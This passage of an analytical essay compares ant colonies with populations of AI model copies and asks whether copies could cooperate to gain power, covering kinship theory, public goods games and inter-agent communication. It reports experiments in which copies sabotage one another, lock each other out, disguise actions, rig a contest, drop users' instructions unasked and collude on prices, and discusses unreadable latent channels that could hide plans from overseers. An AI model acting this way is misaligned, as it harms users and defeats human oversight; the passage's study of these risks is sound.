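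METR can't say how much more, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March it found that changing its statistical assumptions lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but did not regard them as robust. It seems to have published none for the stronger models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra. The time horizon therefore gives only a rough lower limit on what the best agents can do in late 2026.

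The sixteen-hour horizon is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may take much more or much less. A model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, which would be unacceptable in many jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software and similar work, where success is fairly easy to judge. Gaining power over people could also require persuading them, hiding from them or recovering after they notice, and success at software tasks is only indirect evidence that a model can do these things.

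Despite these limits, an agent is very different from an ant. A worker ant's range of behaviors evolved to suit life in her colony, and nobody can give her a new objective in words. An agent can pursue an unfamiliar objective for many steps without help from other copies, and the model that plans a task can often also write the software and emails the task requires.

### Whether abler members gain less from working together

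The maze experiment suggests an objection to the alarming argument. Perhaps ants gain so much from cooperating only because each can do so little. People could already solve the puzzle alone, and working in groups gave them little or no advantage. If more capable individuals gain less from cooperating, a million copies of a capable model might be hardly better than one copy at any given problem.

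This is partly right, because a group cannot improve much on a member that nearly always succeeds. But the gain also depends on how difficult the task is. In a later study from Feinerman's laboratory, reported by Popular Science, ant groups of nearly every size got through the easy mazes, but larger groups were much more efficient in the hard ones. More capable members can also attempt harder tasks, where they may need help again. For example, two mathematicians who gain nothing from adding up a bill together may gain a great deal from working together on a proof.

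Some simple arithmetic shows how much numbers could add. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and one copy has a 50% chance of completing each. Working alone, with one attempt at each stage, it has about one chance in a thousand of completing the whole plan. Now suppose five copies attempt each stage separately and one success is enough. The chance of completing a stage rises to

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97,$$

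and the chance of completing all ten becomes $0.97^{10}$, or about 73%. If each copy had only a 1% chance at each stage, five copies would have about a 5% chance, and the plan would remain hopeless. A chance of 99% at each stage would give one copy about a 90% chance of completing the plan, leaving little for the others to add. On these assumptions, working together helps most when members are fairly able but unreliable, which describes a model working near its 50% time horizon.

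The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Copies with the same weights may well fail in the same way, and a failed attempt to seize power might alert people and ruin the rest of the plan. The calculation also counts only repeated attempts, whereas groups can gain from sharing ideas or dividing up the work. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* tested whether groups of these small monkeys do better than repeated attempts alone would predict, by comparing real groups with "virtual" groups made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups were more likely to solve the problems and solved them faster, mainly because the animals persevered more, especially after one of them had solved a complex task. Marmosets are much more intelligent than ants, so limited ability is not the only reason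 animals gain from company.

Understanding others well may itself increase the gain. Harré and colleagues cite research in which "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, predicted how well human groups performed. An ant doesn't need this ability to pull a piece of food, but members of the silent human groups might have done better if they had understood more accurately what the others were thinking. A copy that can infer what another copy knows could pass on the missing fact or ask for help with the right step.

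Simple members don't always gain from working in a group, either. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, note that ants often carry a load more slowly and less efficiently in a group than alone. They tested whether this is because ants around a load have to pull from awkward positions, but their experiments with a desert species did not support that explanation. Feinerman and Korman discuss searchers that wander at random from one starting point without communicating. In many settings, a large group of them takes almost as long to cover an area as a single searcher, because they keep going over the same ground. More capable searchers could divide the area between them beforehand.

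Another problem with the objection is that it concerns how much a group improves on its members, while a group's power depends on what it can do in total. In the maze, ants gained more from cooperating than people did, but people still did better on average. A population of copies could likewise gain proportionately less than an ant colony and still be far more capable, because each copy is so much more capable than an ant to begin with. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that each extra copy adds as much as the last, but only a weak reason to doubt the capacity of the whole population.

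### Planning, recruiting and refusing

Individual ability also affects the inclination to seek power, because some ways of seeking power require an agent to understand what it is doing. An ant colony can take its neighbours' land without any ant having thought of doing so, whereas a copy can notice that more money or computing capacity would help with a long task and compare ways of getting them. Deliberate power-seeking is therefore possible for a copy, but not necessarily likely, because its other values may stop it, just as Thorstad's values stop him from robbing a bank.

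A copy that formed such a plan could start without waiting for a group. It could also try to recruit others, which a worker ant does only in limited ways, such as leading nestmates to food. Harré and colleagues describe an early example of the necessary skills in Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy. Players of this board game negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the state of the game and what they had told it, chose its own moves accordingly, and sent messages to win their cooperation. It defeated expert players who did not know it was an AI. The rules gave Cicero its goal, so the example shows that an AI system can recruit people to a plan, but not whether an agent would choose to do so for its own ends.

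A copy that understands a plan can also refuse to take part, argue against it or report it to a person. A worker ant cannot object to a raid on another colony because, as far as anyone knows, she has no idea of the raid as a whole. The ability to refuse or report could make a large conspiracy of copies fragile. If 300 copies knew of a plan and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none would report it would be about 5%.

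Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent in this way. If training has strongly disposed a model to report such plans, nearly every copy that understands one may report it, and if training has disposed the model not to, perhaps none will. A copy must also be able to reach a person who will take the report seriously. The ability to understand a plan makes both dissent and power-seeking possible.

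An able copy may also fail to understand the plan because nobody has told it enough. A lead agent could ask one copy to find out which computers run a certain program, another to write a tool for testing that program, and a third to run the tool on a list of addresses. Each request might look like ordinary security work, although together they amount to a break-in. The three copies would be much like ants building a nest, each doing its part without knowing what the parts were for. The lead would still understand the whole plan and could refuse to carry it out, but the others would have much less chance to object. People who want copies to act as a check on one another therefore have a reason to let them see what their work is for.

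## Why ants serve their colony, and whether copies would serve each other

A copy that could refuse to join a plan, or report it, might still go along with it out of something like loyalty to the other copies. Worker ants seem to show such loyalty, since they spend their lives feeding and defending a colony and usually leave no offspring. Biologists explain this largely by the genes that workers share with the young they raise. That explanation depends on how genes spread. Model weights do not spread in that way, so copies would not necessarily be more devoted to one another than ants are, even though they share all their weights.

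### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes an animal give up offspring ought to become rarer, since the animals that carry it have fewer young. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how such a gene could spread all the same. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* applies his idea to insects: if workers share food or defend the nest because of a certain gene, their sacrifice helps siblings survive, and those siblings are likely to carry the same gene. In the form given in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Hamilton's rule is that natural selection can favour helping when

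$$rb > c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and $b$ is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, $r$, is the degree to which they share genes by descent beyond the population average. It is 1 for clones and 0 for two animals picked at random.

Ants have an unusual family tree. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one. A father therefore gives every daughter the same genes, whereas a mother gives each daughter a random half of hers. If two sisters have the same father, the half of their genes that comes from him is identical, and the half that comes from their mother matches half of the time. Their relatedness is

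$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75.$$

Many queens mate with several males. If $k$ males father equal numbers of daughters, two workers have the same father with probability $1/k$, and their average relatedness falls to

$$r = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2k}.$$

Suppose an ant can give up one offspring to let a sister have two more. If the sisters share one father, $rb$ is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, which is more than the 1 she gives up, so selection favours helping. If the sisters have ten fathers between them, $rb$ is only 0.6, and selection favours keeping the offspring.

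| Recipient | Relatedness | Extra offspring needed to outweigh the loss of one |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | More than 1 |
| Sister, one father | 0.75 | More than 1.33 |
| Sister, two fathers | 0.50 | More than 2 |
| Sister, ten fathers | 0.30 | More than 3.33 |

Workers' relatedness of 0.75 to their sisters matters less than it seems, because they also raise brothers, to whom their relatedness is only 0.25. If a colony raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is 0.5, the same as a female's relatedness to her own offspring. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* concludes from this that when parents mate for life, even a tiny advantage in helping them raise more young should favour helpers that don't reproduce. Mating with several males evolved later, and many times. According to *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus*,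 harvester ants and honeybees now have colonies that cooperate despite low relatedness, so close kinship can't be the only reason they cooperate.

### How workers police one another

Hamilton's rule predicts conflict as well as cooperation. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker is related to her own son by 0.5 and to a son of the queen by 0.25, so she should prefer to raise her own. Yet workers in a colony with a queen often produce few males or none. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes two ways workers may prevent one another from reproducing, which biologists call worker policing. Workers attack nestmates whose ovaries are active and remove eggs that other workers have laid.

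The same arithmetic gives one explanation of why workers destroy each other's eggs. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of her relatedness to that worker, or $1/8 + 1/(4k)$. With one father this is 0.375, so a worker would do better if her sisters' sons replaced the queen's. With two fathers it is 0.25, the same as her relatedness to the queen's sons, so neither is better for her. With ten it is 0.15, and she gains by destroying her sisters' eggs and raising the queen's instead. On this explanation, workers that are less closely related have more reason to stop one another from reproducing.

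A second explanation for policing is that a worker who lays eggs harms the colony, for instance by doing less work. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* criticizes biologists for long neglecting this harm and treating relatedness as all-important. An accompanying summary, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), concludes from the evidence that workers police each other partly to keep the colony efficient.

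Ants that reproduce by cloning can help separate the two explanations, since clones have no genetic conflict to settle. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* reports that *Platythyrea punctata* workers still attack nestmates that start to reproduce if enough others already do. By changing the number of young in the nest, the researchers also showed that this policing can make the group more efficient.

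Clonal raider ants kill some of their nestmates, even though the ants in a colony are almost genetically identical. *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant* (Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues, 2013) measured an average relatedness of 0.99 within colonies and concluded that there was little scope for conflict. The colonies alternate between laying eggs and foraging. *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) found that some ants fail to follow this cycle and keep reproducing, and that their nestmates kill them. In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows*, Kronauer compares this to an immune system destroying cancer cells. A cancer cell has nearly the same genes as the rest of the body but no longer responds to the signals that regulate growth. Similarly,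 an AI copy that has picked up a bad instruction could cause trouble for the other copies, however similar its weights are to theirs.

### Cheats among clones

For clones, Hamilton's rule reduces to $b > c$. Selection should favour any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper, and should oppose any cheating that harms other clones more than it benefits the cheat. Yet two insects that reproduce by cloning live by exploiting others, which shows that cloning does not guarantee cooperation.

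The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Every normal female lays eggs without mating while she is young and turns to other work as she ages. Some colonies also contain larger ants, called cheats, that do almost nothing except lay eggs, and many of these belong to a separate genetic lineage. *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2013) reports that in the laboratory, cheats survived better and reproduced more than the workers they lived with, but a group made up only of cheats produced no offspring.

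In the wild, the cheats reduce the reproductive success of their colonies. Genetic evidence suggests that their lineage has nevertheless lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations, because cheats move to new colonies before they ruin the old ones.

The Cape honeybee of South Africa has done more damage. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, which nearly always develop into males. In the Cape subspecies, more than 99% of these eggs develop into females, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. A Cape worker can therefore enter a foreign colony and fill it with near-copies of herself. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* describes how such workers develop active ovaries and a queen-like scent. The host colony loses its queen, the parasites gradually take over, and the colony dies. Since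 1990, these parasites have destroyed thousands of colonies of a neighbouring subspecies each year. All the parasites found in that subspecies' range descend from a single worker, and they have spread over about 275,000 square kilometres.

The review *Cancer* discusses both insects under the heading of "social cancer", but the ant population persists while the bee colonies collapse. *Fast cheater migration stabilizes coexistence in a public goods dilemma on networks* (2017) offers a mathematical model of the difference. In the model, workers and cheats share a nest, only the workers contribute to the common good, and both move towards nests where they would do better. A nest dies if it has too many cheats relative to workers. A group of nests is in danger when workers move much faster than cheats, presumably because the workers desert a struggling nest and leave the cheats behind. Fast-moving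 cheats can save nests that would otherwise collapse. The model matches the two insects only in broad outline and is only a possible explanation of their fates.

Neither insect contradicts Hamilton's rule, because the victims are not clones of the cheats. The Cape bee parasites share nearly all their genes with one another but far fewer with the bees that feed them. A colony of *Pristomyrmex punctatus* usually contains several genetic lines even without cheats, and unrelated ants may work together after colonies merge. A group whose members reproduce by cloning is therefore not necessarily a single clone.

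The groups that contained only cheats are harder to reconcile with the idea that clones must cooperate. Their members came from one lineage and would have done better by working for one another, but their ancestors had been selected for living on other ants' labour. High relatedness allows selection to favour cooperation over many generations, but an animal that lacks the necessary behaviour can't produce it just because it lives among close relatives.

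Copies of a model are in some respects more like the Cape bees than like an ordinary colony. They work among people and other companies' models, and share no weights with either. Even if copies always helped one another, they could do so in ways that harm everyone else.

### Why relatedness does not carry over to copies

An ant helps her sisters because she inherited the behaviour from ancestors whose help let their relatives leave more descendants. She does not do it because she values her genes, and she probably has no notion of genes or sisters. A worker that lays no eggs can pass on her genes only through relatives, mainly the queen's offspring, which is why selection could make her so devoted to the colony.

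Nothing similar happens when one copy of a model helps another. The help does not make the weights more common, because an operator decides how many copies to run. The weights also remain on file when a copy stops. Companies do run more copies of models that customers like, which is a kind of selection, but it favors usefulness to customers rather than helping other copies. Copies have no offspring to count for $b$ and $c$, even though their identical weights might suggest $r = 1$.

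A model could still learn to favour its own copies, either from human writing about family loyalty or from training that rewards groups of copies together. The cause would be the training, and different training could lead identical copies to compete.

Whether copies will serve each other depends on what their goals are about. If two copies both want a certain hospital's records to be accurate, they want the same outcome, so either has a reason to help the other, or even to let itself be shut down if this would improve the records. Suppose instead that each copy wants to get the highest score on its own task. We can describe both goals in the same words, but "its own" refers to a different copy in each case. If only one copy can get the top score, the two are rivals even though their weights are identical.

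| What the goal names | When one copy would help another | When they would clash |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome in the world | Whenever help makes the outcome likelier | When they disagree about how to bring it about |
| Each copy's own task | When help advances its own task too | When the tasks are incompatible |
| Each copy's own score | When a team shares the score | When someone ranks the copies against one another |
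| Each copy's own survival | In return for protection | When there are too few computers for both |

Whether copies share a goal affects how inclined they are to seek power. If a million copies want the same outcome and more power would help bring it about, each has a reason to gain power for all of them, and it doesn't matter to any of them which copy holds it. If each wants only to finish its own task, a copy may still take what it needs, but it has no reason to give it to the others or to keep acquiring more once the task is done. Developers commonly reward an agent for succeeding at its own task, which might favour the second kind of goal. They also try to give a model general values, such as honesty or concern for people, which would be the same for every copy. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights reliably enough to say which kind prevails.

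### Shulman and Hanson on copied minds

The best-known argument that copies would sacrifice themselves for one another is in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discusses emulations, or uploaded human minds. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups, and his argument does not depend on genes.

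Shulman starts with the productivity of emulations. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. The owner of an emulation could save it at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for every short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold for jobs of less than about an hour. The owner could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the most successful. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape such treatment, while a member of a superorganism would accept it.

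Copying could also produce workers whose motives others can trust. The group would test a saved mind thoroughly, in staged situations if necessary, and then run as many copies as the group needed. People's values change with experience, so the copies' values might drift apart, but members could agree to be deleted after a short time, before their values diverged.

Shulman gives several reasons why a mind might agree to be deleted. Some people think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not the continued existence of one particular body. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times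 if other copies carried on her life. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty. If it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, it will want each to care about the other.

Competition would then select against emulations that insist on living longer. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running one, and these emulations can't earn enough to support themselves. War would also favor superorganisms. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for individuals who value their own lives, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. He considers such groups dangerous because they could staff a whole army or police force with a single personality.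 He also thinks they could help prevent disasters, because teams of trusted copies could check that rival states were keeping their agreements.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but "perhaps not by much", and he thinks shared values take a lot of resources to maintain. Animals and human organisations achieve a good deal of loyalty within a brain or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. Hanson suspects this is because values are not a small, separate part of a mind that one can copy elsewhere. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a great deal of work.

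Hanson is also sceptical of Shulman's remedies. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, the group loses much of what its members learn, because there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. The mind that is best on average may also be worse at each task than a specialist, and making minds more loyal might make them less agile. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade can provide most of the benefits Shulman describes with fewer drawbacks. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end it when it could no longer pay to live, without being devoted to a superorganism. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's.

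Neither writer was discussing language models, but operators already use them roughly as Shulman described. They start a copy from the same saved weights for each job and stop it when the job is over. This keeps the copies' dispositions from drifting far apart and adds almost no expense, so on this point Hanson's objection is weaker for current models than for emulations that go on learning. His worry about lost learning applies more directly, since what a copy learns during a task is lost with its context unless something preserves it. A copy that doesn't resist being stopped may not be sacrificing anything, because it may have no preference about whether it continues.

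Hanson's strongest point is that shared values do not guarantee coordination. The silent groups in the maze experiment all wanted to get the load through, but they did worse than people working alone. Copies with a common goal might similarly fail to coordinate, which would limit their ability to gain power even if they were all inclined to seek it.

### Copies in a public goods game

Economists study cooperation with public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing less and still taking an equal share of the pot.

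Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran such a game for 15 rounds with groups of seven agents, all running on the same model. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and no instruction about what to aim for. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Those running on OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 5.4, and in 69% of their decisions they gave a quarter of their tokens or less. This suggests that identical weights are not enough to make agents cooperate.

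The players could also choose to join an institution in which members paid to reward or punish one another, a rough counterpart to worker policing. The Llama and GPT-4o agents nearly always joined, but they relied almost entirely on rewards. People in a similar game punished more often than they rewarded. The o1-mini agents joined only 28% of the time.

These agents had no reason to think they were playing against themselves. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, asked whether being told so makes a difference. In their first study, two models played 20 rounds. Each received 10 points a round and could contribute any number of them. The program multiplied the total $T$ by 1.6 and split it, so a model that contributed $C$ points earned

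$$(10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}.$$

A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but if both players contributed everything, each earned 16 points instead of 10. The researchers told the models to prioritise the common good ("collective"), told them to maximise their own payoff ("selfish"), or gave them only the rules. They tried all nine pairings of these instructions. For each pairing, they ran 100 games in which they described the opponent as another AI agent and 100 in which they called it by the model's own name. That name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

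Long and Teplica then repeated the study with reworded instructions, without asking the models to explain their choices or reminding them every round whom they were playing. The table gives the change in average contribution, in points per round, when a model was told it was playing itself and both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Collective, first study | Collective, reworded | Selfish, first study | Selfish, reworded |
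|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, Long and Teplica write that all models gave noticeably less when told they were facing themselves, in both collective and selfish pairs. But their own figures show that the selfish pairs gave between 1.96 and 3.25 points more, and they conclude elsewhere that the selfish instruction led to more cooperation in this condition. The statement about selfish pairs giving less is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

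The selfish result makes some sense, because a player who expects its opponent to choose exactly as it does expects 16 points each if it contributes and 10 each if it doesn't. It is harder to see why models asked to serve the common good would trust themselves less than a stranger. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been wary of an opponent with abilities like their own, but the models seldom mentioned this in their explanations.

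Neither effect held up well after the rewording. Across all nine pairings and four models, the average size of the change fell from about 1.8 points to about 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of the 36 comparisons. Long and Teplica describe the effects as slightly less pronounced, which seems to understate the difference. They changed several things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. The reminders may have made the models suspicious, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on being told again whom it was playing.

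Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played together under the same instruction, for 50 games in each condition. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 now gave more when told it was playing itself, by up to about 2.5 points, and so did Llama 4, by up to 1.5 points. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave more, Llama 4 gave less, and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. The results for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

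These games were small, and the models are now more than a year old. The results suggest that telling a model it is playing against itself can change its behaviour, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the instruction and even the wording. If copies had a stable loyalty to each other, the results should have been more consistent.

### Copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. At most one copy could fully succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

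All the models soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, locked one another out of the computer and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Some conflicts ended when one copy shut out the rest by force. Others ended when all but one gave up or the copies agreed on a truce.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the comparison, ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. But greater ability did not always make the copies gentler. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace.

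In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed the harmful programs they had written and asked a person to step in. Some Mythos 5 copies instead held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The copy working in Rust privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it would probably win. The losers accepted the result and dropped their instructions without asking the users who had given them.

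The experiment did not test whether copies that know they are copies are loyal to each other. One Mythos Preview copy, for example, expressed concern about harming "real colleagues". The researchers also designed the task to produce a conflict, although they say a real case inspired it. The experiment still shows that copies with identical weights can treat each other as enemies when their tasks clash. The fighting was power-seeking on a very small scale. A copy whose only goal was to finish its program had a reason to take control of the computer, and a stronger reason once other copies were trying to take control too.

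Copies that quarrel with each other can still unite against people. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents acted as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. None of them had to care about the others' profits, because higher prices benefited every seller and only the customers lost.

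## How members communicate and share what they learn

The competing sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment agreed on a minimum price in only a few sentences. Ants have nothing like sentences, and an ant passes on very little information, even to her nestmates. Copies of a model can send each other long messages, and their developer can combine what many copies learn into a single set of weights. These are large advantages, but groups of agents often use them poorly.

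### What an ant can tell her nestmates

Researchers can measure how long an ant takes to pass on a known amount of information, even though nobody has deciphered what ants communicate when they touch antennae. *The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence* (Ryabko and Reznikova, 2009) reviews experiments in which scouts had to tell other ants the way through a maze. The path forked up to six times, and only one end point held syrup. The researchers chose that end point by tossing a coin at each fork. Specifying one of two equally likely options takes one bit of information, so a route with six turns contains six bits.

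Researchers put a scout on the syrup and let her walk home, where she touched antennae with some of the three to eight foragers on her team. Meanwhile, they swapped the maze for an identical clean one containing only water, so that the foragers could not follow a scent. They kept the scout away and let the team search. Over 338 trials, teams went straight to the right end point far more often than expected by chance. In a separate check on one route with four turns, ants that had not met a scout took nearly six minutes on average to find the trough, while ants that had met one took 36 seconds.

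The more turns there were, the longer the scout spent with her team. Ryabko and Reznikova describe the length of the contact by

$$t = ai + b,$$

where $i$ is the number of turns and $b$ allows for anything else the scout communicates. They give $a$ as 0.738 for one species and 1.094 for another and call these figures bits per minute, although in this equation $a$ must be minutes per bit. The slip makes little difference, since a scout passes on roughly one bit a minute either way. Human speech conveys about 39 bits a second, according to Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, who compared 17 languages. That is more than 2,000 times as fast.

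Scouts seem to shorten their messages when they can. They took less time to describe a regular route, such as one that always turned left, than an irregular route of the same length. In later experiments the maze was a row of 30 branches. Reznikova (2023), in *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour*, reports that scouts at first needed 70 to 82 seconds to direct their team to branch 11. The researchers then put the food on two of the branches much more often than on the rest. Once the ants were used to this, directions to branch 11 took only 5 to 15 seconds. Reznikova thinks the scouts had started to name the nearer of the two favoured branches and say how far the food was from it.

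That interpretation claims much more than the timings show. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* objects that there is no direct evidence that the ants count branches, since they may measure distance instead. This objection is weaker for the forking maze, where every end point is the same number of turns from the entrance. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* found the timings consistent with longer messages for deeper mazes, but it analysed the same 338 trials, so it is not an independent check. Reznikova writes that only a few species of red wood ant communicate this way, and that most of the roughly 15,000 ant species communicate more simply.

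### Bee dances and scent trails

A honeybee can also tell other bees how to reach a place they have never visited. As *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* explains, a bee that has found food runs in a straight line on the comb while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between her run and the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the duration of the run gives the distance.

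Schürch and Ratnieks (2015), in *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, calculated how much this tells the other bees. They subtracted the uncertainty that remains after a dance from the uncertainty before it:

$$I = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}.$$

Schürch and Ratnieks assumed that, before a bee's dance, the food could be in any direction and at any distance up to 14 km. The dance conveys about 4.5 bits about distance, narrowing it to a range with a standard deviation of about 147 metres, and another 2.9 bits about direction. The total of 7.4 bits is enough to pick out one of about 170 equally likely places. This total depends on the assumed range, and would be one bit lower if bees never flew further than 7 km. Schürch and Ratnieks point out that a small amount of information can be very valuable if it is the right information and the bees know how to use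 it.

Ants that lay scent trails can communicate without meeting. This is stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the concept in 1959 to explain how termites build. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (Crosscombe and Sato, 2023) describes a trail as a heavily compressed message, because other ants have to work out where the food is from the positions of the scent and the nest. A trail can guide any number of ants, including ants that were asleep when a nestmate laid it, but it can't convey when the food will run out.

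### Text messages and shared files

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a copy writes 50 tokens a second and has a vocabulary of 128,000 to choose from. If all of them were equally likely, each choice would convey $\log_2 128{,}000$, or about 17 bits, and the copy would send

$$50 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 850$$

bits a second. This is an upper limit, because in any sensible text some words are much more likely than others. But a copy that managed only a tenth of it would still convey about twice as much as a person speaking, and about 5,000 times as much as a wood ant scout.

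The difference in reach may matter more than the difference in speed. A scout contacts one to four foragers, while a copy can post a message where thousands of copies will read it. Models also read much faster than they write. A copy can explain why something works, attach a program, or say what to do if the program fails. If one copy finds a way into a computer system, it can give the others the method as well as the location.

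Copies can use stigmergy too. When an agent saves notes or code in a shared folder, another agent can continue the work without the two exchanging messages. These traces don't have to be intended as messages. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the agents kept colluding after the researchers removed every direct channel. They watched a public board of everyone's prices and matched one another to the penny. So cutting off messages between copies is not enough to stop them from coordinating if they can still see what the others do.

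However, people can also read text. An operator who keeps the messages and files can search them for signs of a plan to gain power. But a large population may produce far more text than anyone has time to read, and copies might learn to disguise what they mean.

### Passing on internal states

Researchers are also trying to let agents communicate without text. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a set of numbers for every token and stores them in the KV (key-value) cache, which the model uses as it writes. Normally, an agent receives only the words of another agent's message and has to build its own cache from them. In "latent communication", it receives the other agent's cache and continues from there.

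Sharing a cache works most easily between copies of one model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes joining the first agent's cache to the second agent's instructions at every layer and renumbering the positions so that the model treats the two as one text. Its experiments used only agents running the same model, because a different model might not be able to interpret the cached numbers. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four agents from one model work in sequence. The first three reason without writing text and add their results to a growing cache, and only the last writes its answer as text.

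In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers of 16 bits in each layer, every token adds about 2.6 million bits to the cache, whereas identifying the token takes at most 17. An identical copy would produce the same cache by reading the same text, so the extra bits add nothing it could not have computed itself. Sending the cache is useful when the receiver would otherwise see only a summary of what the sender read or thought, or when reading everything again would take too long. *KVCOMM* (2025), which is mainly about saving time, lets agents reuse one another's caches for shared text. With three agents on one processor, this made the reading stage about 6.7 times as fast.

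Some evidence suggests that the method also improves answers. According to *KVMARK* (2026), an earlier system, LatentMAS, needed no extra training and was consistently more accurate than agents exchanging text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming. Other researchers found ways to send only 10 to 20% of the positions in the cache. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) examines when the exchange is worthwhile, which is still unsettled.

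Most agents still communicate in words, but if latent communication becomes common, groups of copies will be harder to supervise. A person can't read a cache, so a copy could inherit another's intention to deceive the operator without any suspicious message. An attacker could also change a cache without leaving such a message, a problem that both *KVMARK* and *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) address. *When Latent Agents Lie* mentions mixed systems that use some text to keep the agents easier to control.

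### Sending and averaging weights

The third channel is the weights. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second could transfer them in 40 seconds. Sending the same number of bits as text, at 850 bits a second, would take about 600 years.

| Channel | Information conveyed |
|---|---|
| Wood ant scout | About 1 bit a minute |
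| Honeybee dance | About 7.4 bits for the whole message |
| Human speech | About 39 bits a second |
| Text written by one copy | At most about 850 bits a second |
| Weights over a 400-gigabit link | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits in 40 seconds |

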